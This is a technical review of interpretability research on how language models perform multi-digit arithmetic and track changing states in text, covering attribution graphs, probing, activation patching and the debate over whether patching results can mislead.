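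GPT-J's errors also fit the helix well. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10, such as 13 and 23, occupy the same points on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle and the line separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was simply failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the units digits added up to 10 or more. However, a bag of rules dominated by remainders could produce the same errors, so they don't show which account is right.

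For addition, the rotation and heuristic accounts seem mostly to describe the same computation at different levels, though the evidence for organised groups comes from a single layer of one model. The heuristic account also covers multiplication and division, where the helix explains less. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the numbers tested. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands only up to 99, and GPT-J's number representations change abruptly at 100. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300, so many of their sums involved numbers for which nobody had tested this helix.

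## Longer sums: parallel pathways and the search for a carried digit

In column addition, you start with the units, write down one digit and carry any ten into the next column. Researchers who studied short sums in Llama 3 found little sign of this procedure, and the digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues patched didn't seem to handle carrying. A study of a commercial model suggests how a model can add correctly without it.

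### Tracing 36 + 59

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=". It uses attribution graphs, which map the steps behind one output on one prompt.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It consists of 30 million features, artificial neurons of which only about 235 are active at a typical token. This makes many of them easier to interpret. The researchers then held the attention weights at the values they had in the real model. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

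contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Error terms account for the difference between the substitute model and the real one. Finally, the researchers remove the least important parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

To find out what each feature does, they plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Two main pathways stood out, along with others of intermediate precision:

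| Pathway | Feature for one number | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The only number in the nineties that ends in 5 is 95, so together the pathways determine the answer. The school method adds the tens digits, 3 and 5, to get 8, then adds a carried 1 to reach 9. The size pathway doesn't need a carried digit because it estimates the sum of the full numbers, including their units digits.

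The lookup features solve a problem that arises because each feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose the first number contributes f and the second contributes g. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Lookup features provide an intermediate step. Features for sums ending in 5 collect signals from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on.

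### Suppressing one pathway at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the real model to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size pathway but left the last-digit pathway mostly intact.

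The 98 ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, while adding the remaining 6 to itself would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these digits.

The interventions are good evidence that the pathways are separable, but they don't show how the model combines them. If it simply chose the number closest to 92 with the right last digit, suppressing the 6 should have given 88, not 98. However, "near 92" is only a rough label, and other size features may favour higher numbers.

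### The same lookup in a citation

The companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 also responds in text without a written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that this observation would end at minute 45.

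The lookup for 6 and 9 also responds in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960 and published its 36th volume in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

A lookup result can also be an intermediate step. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Together with features that indicate a further multiplication, they also feed the pathway that leads to 27.

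Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. It described the school method, with 6 + 9 = 15 and a carried 1. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learns to add by a separate process. The graph contains no sign of a carry, but it is incomplete, so the substitute may have failed to capture one.

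### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show that a head moved information but not why it attended to that token. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though suppressing a feature can affect the answer. The substitute model might also reproduce the original model's activations through different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over later layers.

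The interventions are also coarse, usually changing whole groups of features over whichever range of layers has the largest effect. The method partly guarantees agreement with the graph for features within that range, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can plot a feature's response to every possible two-digit sum. Before they had these plots, Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly thought that a lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5.

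### What a carry swap should change

A rough estimate and a last digit are enough for 36 + 59, but a longer sum also has digits in between. Each of them depends on the incoming carry, the amount that arrives from the column to the right. If a and b are the digits in a column and c is its incoming carry, then

answer digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

outgoing carry = (a + b + c) / 10, rounded down

For 2347 + 1526 = 3873, the columns are:

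| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 2 | 7 + 6 |
| Incoming carry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column total | 3 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose an experimenter changes the tens column's incoming carry from 1 to 0. The tens digit should fall from 7 to 6 and the other digits should stay the same, giving 3863. The replacement could come from 5131 + 2252 = 7383, where nothing carries into the tens. If the patch transferred the tens digit of that sum instead of its carry, the answer would be 3883.

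In some sums, the change should spread further. In 2347 + 1556 = 3903, the tens add up to 10 with the carry from the ones and 9 without it. Removing that carry should therefore change the hundreds digit too, giving 3893.

### Layers within each digit group

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for carries in Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, where each carry can be 0, 1 or 2. The model writes its answer from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right.

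When projected onto a two-dimensional map, the final-layer activations from which the model predicts the fifth digit formed ten groups, one for each output digit. Each group contained three bands, one for each value of the incoming carry. A linear probe decoded the carry with 96.8% accuracy.

For correct answers, though, the same layers might reflect the column sum rather than the carry, because for a given output digit, each carry corresponds to a different final digit of the column sum. If the output digit is 3, a carry of 0 means that the digits in the column add up to a number ending in 3, a carry of 1 means a sum ending in 2, and a carry of 2 means a sum ending in 1. A probe decoded the column sum even more accurately (98.6%).

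Wen and colleagues also propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, before settling on a whole carry:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Among activations with the same column sum, the position on the map shifted gradually as Φ increased.

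This proposal predicts where errors should occur. If the model's estimate of Φ has a random error with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. An error is then almost impossible at Φ = 1.51 but has a probability of about 21% at Φ = 1.96. The model's off-by-one errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. With four and five numbers to add, the best-fitting σ rose to 0.12 and 0.25.

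However, a column-by-column method could produce a similar pattern. When Φ is close to a whole number, the carry often depends on columns further to the right, and a method that sometimes failed to account for those columns would also make errors in those cases.

The steering experiment is inconclusive. Wen and colleagues took columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3 and found the average activation for an output of 4 (carry 1) and for an output of 5 (carry 2). Pushing final-layer activations along the line between these averages switched the output between 4 and 5, and errors near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two averages differ in their output digit as well as their carry. Since no layers follow, the push may have favoured one digit over the other. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the addition circuit.

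A test with two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, gives better evidence that the carry is the weak point. Digits calculated from the two probes were right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the column-sum probe's output with the true sum raised this to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

### Carries that probes can read but patches can't control

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the incoming carry more directly, using two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The SFT version had been trained on example answers, and the Full version had also gone through all later training, including reinforcement learning. Both wrote out their working before giving an answer.

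Linear probes at the end of the prompt decoded incoming carries with 71.1% accuracy in SFT and 73.8% in Full, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, accuracy was 57.2% and 60.8%, little or no better than guessing. The probes may have missed carry information in the activations, since Dalton trained them on at most 192 problems and each activation has 4,096 dimensions.

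Dalton then tried three ways to change the carry, using problems where the swap should alter one answer digit but not the outgoing carry.

- **Editing along the probe's direction.** Moving one activation to the average position for the opposite carry made the predicted answer no more likely than moving it the same distance in random directions.
- **DAS.** Dalton used a version that also learns how large a part of the activation to swap, and trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems. On 64 new pairs, it produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for SFT and 12.5% for Full. It often changed other digits too, especially in SFT, where they all stayed the same in only 62.5% of cases.
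- **Activation patching.** Dalton replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the model worked out the target column, at layer 27 of 32. On 64 controlled pairs, this never produced the complete predicted answer in either version. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, so the patch mostly failed without doing wider damage.

Dalton gives several reasons why these failures don't rule out a carry variable. The model might spread the carry over more tokens or layers than the patches covered, or encode it nonlinearly. The patches might have been in the wrong places, or DAS training might have missed a solution. The model might also divide up the calculation without a separate carry, in which case the experiments tested for the wrong variable.

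The model may also be able to recover a carry from nearby text, since a patch to eight tokens leaves the earlier text in place. In another experiment, on 51 problems, Dalton prevented the model from attending to the step in its working where it used a carry. This disrupted the answer digit hardly more than blocking a random step. Also blocking the preceding step, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted Full's answers significantly more than blocking a random pair. However, blocking both steps also disrupted other digits, so the effect may not be specific to the carry.

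### A multiplication model with room for the carry

Qwen and Olmo were not designed to make a carry easy to find. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small six-layer transformers only to multiply four-digit numbers, without writing out intermediate steps. Three networks trained with a space between digits, as in "0 1 2 3 * 0 4 5 6 =", got 89%, 80% and 78% of products completely right. The only network they trained without spaces got 1%.

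The spaces may help because the network predicts each answer digit from the token before it. Without spaces, that token is another digit, so the same activation has to represent one digit and predict the next. A space has no digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues have not tested this explanation against others, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow. Separators don't help every model. Putting vertical bars between the digits lowered Full's accuracy on Dalton's additions from 85.9% to 56.3%, although the two sets of sums were different.

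Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and here they reached 30. In the middle layers, the activations at the space before the thousands digit formed a ring, and the incoming carry determined their position around it.

To test whether the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues patched the activation at that space from one problem into another with a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. Suppose the products in a column add up to 47. A carry of 10 gives 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 gives 52 and the digit 2. Patching from the second problem into the first should change the 7 to a 2. For the thousands digit and these two carries, patching produced the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. The last layer could still use information from the unpatched tokens, so the patch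 alone might not have determined the digit.

The results were less clear for the next digit to the left. Patching the space before that digit had no effect until after the fifth layer, and even then it worked in only 15% of cases. In the third and fourth layers, patching the space one digit further left worked in 36–39% of cases. The digit there depends on the same carry, and the network appears to compute the carry at that space before passing it on.

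This is much stronger causal evidence than anyone has found for carries in Qwen or Olmo, but the patch might have transferred the column total, 52, instead of the carry, 5. Both would give the digit 2. Satariyan and colleagues point out that problems with different column sums would distinguish the two. If the source had a column sum of 44 and a carry of 5, transferring the carry would still give 2 in the example, while transferring the total of 49 would give 9.

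## Following a changing situation in text

A story or a set of instructions has a state that changes along the way, as a long sum does. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses an example in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy.

At this point, a model can identify what is in Box R by finding the object mentioned with it. Then someone swaps the contents of R and S, so Box R now contains the sock. No sentence states this, so the model has to combine the original description with the swap. Researchers call both abilities entity tracking, but only the second involves updating a fact.

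### Updating at once or working it out later

A model might update its record at each event. Its activations would encode the new contents of all three boxes by the full stop after the swap, and the model would only need to look up one of them to answer a later question. Alternatively, the model might leave the original pairs unchanged, store some information about the swap, and combine the two only when asked about Box R.

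Activation patching can help distinguish these hypotheses. The base prompt swaps the contents of boxes R and S, and the source prompt swaps those of R and T instead. The patch copies the model's state at the full stop after the swap from the source run into the base run. If the model has stored the new arrangement there, its answers should change from sock to toy for R, from rabbit to sock for S, and from toy to rabbit for T. If the model works out the answer later, the patch should have much less effect.

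The hypotheses also differ on whether the model still needs the word "sock" from the opening description when it reaches the question. It has to retrieve that word if it waits for the question before working out what has changed, but not if it has already updated its record.

### Finding an object by its place in the list

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the simpler case in which nothing changes. They described seven boxes with one object each, then asked Llama-7B about one box. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. A circuit of 72 attention heads did equally well when the researchers replaced all other heads' outputs with averages. Random sets of 72 heads got nothing right. The researchers left the MLPs in place throughout, so the circuit describes how information moves between tokens but not everything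 the model does with it.

To find out what the heads carry, Prakash and colleagues patched their outputs from a source prompt into a base prompt with different boxes and objects. Suppose the base prompt asks about its first box and the source prompt about its third. The model should then name the source's object if the patched heads carry the object, or the third object in the base prompt if they carry a position. Two groups of heads in the middle of the circuit mainly carried the position, and a later group used it to retrieve the object. For Box R, the model would thus first work out "first pair" and then retrieve "rabbit".

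A version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic was right 82% of the time and used largely the same circuit as the original. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fine-tuned model's object-fetching heads into the original model, it did about as well as the fine-tuned one.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that position becomes a noisy cue for pairs in the middle of longer lists. They found that models also retrieve an object through the word paired with it or through a direct pointer to the object.

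### Combining a chain of swaps

A single swap requires only one correction to this lookup, but in a chain of swaps, each swap acts on the result of the earlier ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied such chains without the boxes and objects. Their inputs were sequences of 100 permutations, or rearrangements, of three or five items, and the model had to predict the complete arrangement after every step. They generated a million sequences and trained on 90% of them, in most cases by fine-tuning Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

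The task is broader than it looks because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical formulas, can be translated into permutations of five items.

Like Othello-GPT, Pythia-160M has too few layers (12) to replay a long sequence one step at a time. But any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, which allows the model to combine neighbouring steps before it knows what came earlier. Here are four swaps of the boxes' contents:

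| Step | Box R | Box S | Box T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rabbit | sock | toy |
| 1. Swap R and S | sock | rabbit | toy |
| 2. Swap S and T | sock | toy | rabbit |
| 3. Swap R and S | toy | sock | rabbit |
| 4. Swap S and T | toy | rabbit | sock |

Steps 1 and 2 together move the contents of S to R, of T to S, and of R to T. Steps 3 and 4 do the same again. A model can work out both of these combined moves in one layer, then join them in the next. Each further layer doubles the number of steps covered:

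h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

Here h(t, l) is the rearrangement stored at step t after layer l, and the dot means "followed by". This procedure is an associative scan. Its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 100 steps need seven rounds of combining.

A variant first computes parity, which is whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps, so a model can compute it in a few layers however long the sequence is. After four swaps, an even number, only three of the six arrangements are possible, and a scan then chooses among them.

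### What patching should show at each layer

To tell these mechanisms apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first step. For example, the source could be the four swaps above, and the base the same swaps with the first changed to R and T, so that the boxes end up with the rabbit, sock and toy they started with. The experimenter copies the states at the first few steps from the source run into the base run, at one layer, and counts how many steps must be copied before the final answer changes to toy, rabbit, sock.

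Suppose for simplicity that each layer performs one round of combining:

| Layer patched | One swap per layer | All swaps in one layer | Associative scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |
| After layer 1 | 2 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| After layer 2 | 3 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| After layer 3 | 4 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |

After layer 1 of the scan, step 2 holds the combined effect of the first two swaps, and step 4 will read it from there, so copying only step 1 is too late. After layer 2, step 4 already holds the result of all four swaps, so only copying step 4 works. The columns differ much more clearly in longer sequences, because the required number doubles with each layer in the scan but grows by one per layer when the model handles one swap at a time.

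For this pair, the parity variant should look like the ordinary scan, since both sequences contain four swaps. Replacing the base's first swap with a step that changes nothing leaves three swaps. Once the model has computed parity, step 4 holds "odd", and copying earlier steps can't correct that. The patch should then produce an arrangement with the wrong parity, even though the rest of the information comes from the source.

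Some of the trained models matched the associative scan, and the rest matched the parity variant. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any model applied one step per layer or all steps at once. In the parity models, patches in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd steps. The clearest example was a head in a model trained on three items, which attended significantly more to odd steps at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in a comparable scan model was 3.3%.

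Li, Guo and Andreas point out that matching a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to use the corresponding algorithm. The parity result is particularly convincing, though, because it predicts a specific kind of wrong answer.

### How training affects the mechanism

Two copies of the same model could learn different mechanisms just because they saw the training data in a different order. Size made little difference, but the architecture and earlier training did:

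| Model or earlier training | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or from scratch | Roughly half each |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | Mostly the scan |
| Pythia, from scratch | Mostly parity first |
| From scratch, then next-token prediction on documents with topics | Always the scan |
| From scratch, then parity prediction | Parity first |

The "documents with topics" were sequences of permutation symbols in which some symbols tended to occur together. Training on random sequences had no such effect. Training on parity also made pretrained Pythia models switch consistently from the scan to the parity variant.

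Scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity models did. Parity models often still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right.

Some transformers never get beyond a shortcut of this kind. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch, including one trained for five million updates to track the arrangement of four items. Between steps 17 and 100, that model got the parity right 99.67% of the time. Parity leaves 12 possible arrangements, and when the model had the parity right, it chose the correct arrangement only 8.28% of the time, about what random guessing among the 12 would give. It reliably gave the exact arrangement for only the first nine steps. The failure may be partly because the networks in the main experiments had only four layers, while a scan of 100 steps needs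 seven rounds.

Recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and carry a state forward, behaved differently. Zhang and Li tested six that were tracking the arrangement of five items, at a stage in training when each could narrow it to three possibilities. They replaced a small part of each network's state with the same part from another run. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the transplanted state, as updated by later inputs. We would expect this from a network that rewrites its record at each event.

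### How well pretrained models keep track

Models trained on ordinary text often don't need to compose successive changes to track a situation. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers can often turn state tracking into retrieval, because they can re-examine everything in their input. An instruction like "Move the toy to Box R" names both the object and its new location, so a model can find where the toy is from the latest instruction that moves it.

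Small models seem to locate an object by using the last instruction that moved it. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, Pythia and TinyStories models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models' accuracy declined as the number of boxes and moves increased. In GPT-2 XL, patching identified a few important attention heads, which attended mainly to the destination in the last instruction to move the object. This strategy fails after a swap, because the swap instruction doesn't name any objects.

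The same study gave models sequences of abstract states and actions, such as "Take action M, go to state b." They did best with few states and a long history, and worst with many states and few examples of the transitions. Patching the earlier state or the action showed that this information didn't reliably reach the final token. The study attributes most of the models' success to pattern matching.

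Larger models do much better, at least in simple stories. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked models where an object ended up after characters had moved up to four objects. When the models had to choose between continuations, accuracy rose from 53.5% for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 89.6% for the largest (12 billion). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect. People, who had 40 seconds to read each story, got 79.3% right on a similar multiple-choice test.

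Listing everything in a box is harder than locating one object. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used seven boxes and up to 12 instructions to put, remove or move objects. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave a box's exact contents 91.3% of the time after one change to that box, and 57.3% after seven.

### No complete record of the boxes

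Tang and colleagues then tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a record of the boxes by training probes on the last token of the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to predict which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, against about 12% by chance. Probes trained to predict whether an object was in the box named in the sentence were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. At the last token, the models apparently represent the contents of the named box but not those of the others.

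The models also didn't seem to process the changes one layer at a time. If they had, a box's earlier contents should have been easiest to decode in earlier layers, but the probe results showed no such order.

This evidence is correlational and doesn't rule out a complete record elsewhere. Tang and colleagues also probed the box labels in each instruction, where a running record might be, but only in the last layer. CodeLlama was also poor at the task in the format they used. After a single change, it gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes in only 12.6% of cases, so it may be the wrong model to search for a full record.

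Tang and colleagues have causal evidence for how models handle individual instructions. Putting an object into a box uses a mechanism much like the one Prakash and colleagues found. When an instruction removes an object, the model instead appears to attach a "remove tag" to the object's name, which makes that object a less likely answer. Tang and colleagues erased the tag by deleting the directions their probes used to detect it. When they did this at the object's name in an early layer, CodeLlama often listed the object again. Doing the same at the box's label had no effect.

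So the tag seems to mean "removed" and not "removed from this box". This predicts some odd mistakes. Suppose the toy is in Box T and an instruction removes a toy from Box R. The toy in Box T should stay where it is, but the model may leave it out. Tang and colleagues tested three situations of this kind, with 300 prompts each, and then tried to correct the mistakes by erasing the tag:

| Situation | Mistakes, CodeLlama 13B | Mistakes, Llama 70B | Corrected, CodeLlama 13B | Corrected, Llama 70B |
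|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Remove one of two identical objects | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first row is open to another interpretation, because a reader might assume the instruction named the wrong box. The second row is better evidence for a tag that does not depend on boxes. The correction rates come from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic, and the last one is based on only a few mistakes.

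### Redirecting the lookup after a swap

Oh and Demberg used the swap of R and S to test the two hypotheses more directly in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Patching showed that information about the object reached the answer directly from the word "sock" in the opening description, while information about the boxes passed through the sentence describing the swap.

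They also patched the full stop after the swap and asked about each box in turn. This had a limited effect, mainly on the answer about Box R. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The result at the colon fits either hypothesis, like a late patch at the equals sign of a sum. But the weak effect at the full stop is what we would expect if the model hadn't yet worked out the new arrangement. The effect could also be weak because the record was spread over several tokens and survived the patch, as with the carries that Dalton failed to change.

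Oh and Demberg then found a circuit that uses 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma 2 9B. With only those heads active, the model ranked the right object above the other two in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. The circuits in two of the other three models scored between 84% and 91%. In the third, Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit and the full model both scored 71%.

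One group of heads in Gemma 2 9B appears to select which pair to read from. The researchers used a source prompt that listed Box S first, so the answer after the swap was in the first pair. Copying only these heads' attention pattern from that prompt into the base run, where the first object was the rabbit, raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. As a control, they copied the pattern from a prompt with different objects in the same positions, and the logit of that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore transferred a location rather than an object.

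An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a query vector at the current token with that earlier token's key vector. Oh and Demberg proposed that both vectors contain a binding ID, a marker shared by a box and its object. They shifted the query from one pair's ID to another's. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed which pair received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the keys to match largely cancelled the effect on attention.

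The results were less clear in the other models. The effects were much smaller in Gemma 3 12B. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the keys had a substantial effect, but shifting the query affected the answer no more than a random shift did. All four models may redirect the lookup, but the evidence that they do so by matching IDs in queries and keys is good only for Gemma 2 9B.

### Where the studies disagree

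Both 2026 studies support the hypothesis that pretrained models work out the answer when asked, but they differ on what a model stores before then. According to Tang and colleagues, a removal leaves a mark on the object regardless of the box, while Oh and Demberg report that a swap leaves information connecting two particular boxes. The instructions could explain this difference, since a removal names an object and a swap names only boxes.

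It is also unclear how models use the order of events. Tang and colleagues describe a model that gathers all the relevant instructions in parallel. A simple tag can't show whether an object was put back after it was removed. Yet Llama 3.1 70B got this wrong only 1% of the time, so it must have some way to use the order. Oh and Demberg can't explain how, because only one swap in their prompts affected the answer.

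Tang and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Li, Guo and Andreas, whose models combined steps over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that this computation is unnecessary when the instructions name the objects. The training also differed, since Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the full arrangement after every step, which ordinary text rarely requires. Even in their scan models, each position combined the earlier steps separately instead of updating one running record.

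A long chain of swaps described in ordinary language would be a better test, because the last mention of an object would no longer give its location and a model would have to combine the swaps in order. Neither of the 2026 studies tried this, so researchers have still found the associative scan only in models trained specifically to compose permutations.

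## When a successful intervention misleads

In most of the causal evidence so far, an intervention changed the output as a hypothesis predicted. This shows that the changed activation can produce that output, but the model may normally produce it in some other way. The risk of being misled is greatest when an optimiser chooses the change, because it may find a way to produce the desired output that the model never uses.

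### A patch that works through an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network turns a number x into three hidden values and computes its output from them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. h₁ also holds a copy of the input but does not affect the output. h₂ is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

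Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by 4 × (1, 0, 1). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all:

1. The two states differ by 4/√2 along v.
2. Moving the base state that far along v adds (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1).
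4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

Patching along v reproduces the full effect without changing the one value that normally carries the number. The two runs differ in h₁, which does not affect the output, and the patch uses that difference to change h₂, which does affect the output but is normally constant. Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does patching h₂ alone, because it replaces 0 with 0. Someone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along v.

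Real transformers have the kinds of directions such a patch needs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues call directions like these, and like h₁, disconnected. They call a direction dormant if, like h₂, it could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use.

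Makelov and colleagues tested whether DAS would combine the two, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained DAS to find a single direction for that position, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it. They then measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, as a percentage of the original difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

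| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Model switches to wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect survives both checks. The connected part there is the part that three attention heads known to fetch the name can read. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't reflect anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions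 in any MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, agree that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they point out that one can also describe the toy network as computing x − x + x. The perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) contribute x, −x and x to the output. On this description, v carries the input, and another direction normally cancels its contribution to the output.

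Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. They find cancellation less plausible in real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The result with random weights supports their view, since training can't have produced the cancellation there.

The reply also questions the test that keeps only the connected part of a direction. In the toy network, the connected part of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that everyone considers genuine fails the test. The same calculation for v gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does slightly better. Rescaling the connected parts to unit length makes both outputs 5. Wu and colleagues say rescaling makes the problem worse, but the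 direct calculation doesn't support this. In this network, the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. It was more informative in GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. They also show that a percentage fall in logit difference can make a small effect look large. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour is the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that models often combine several contributions to the same signal, so three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

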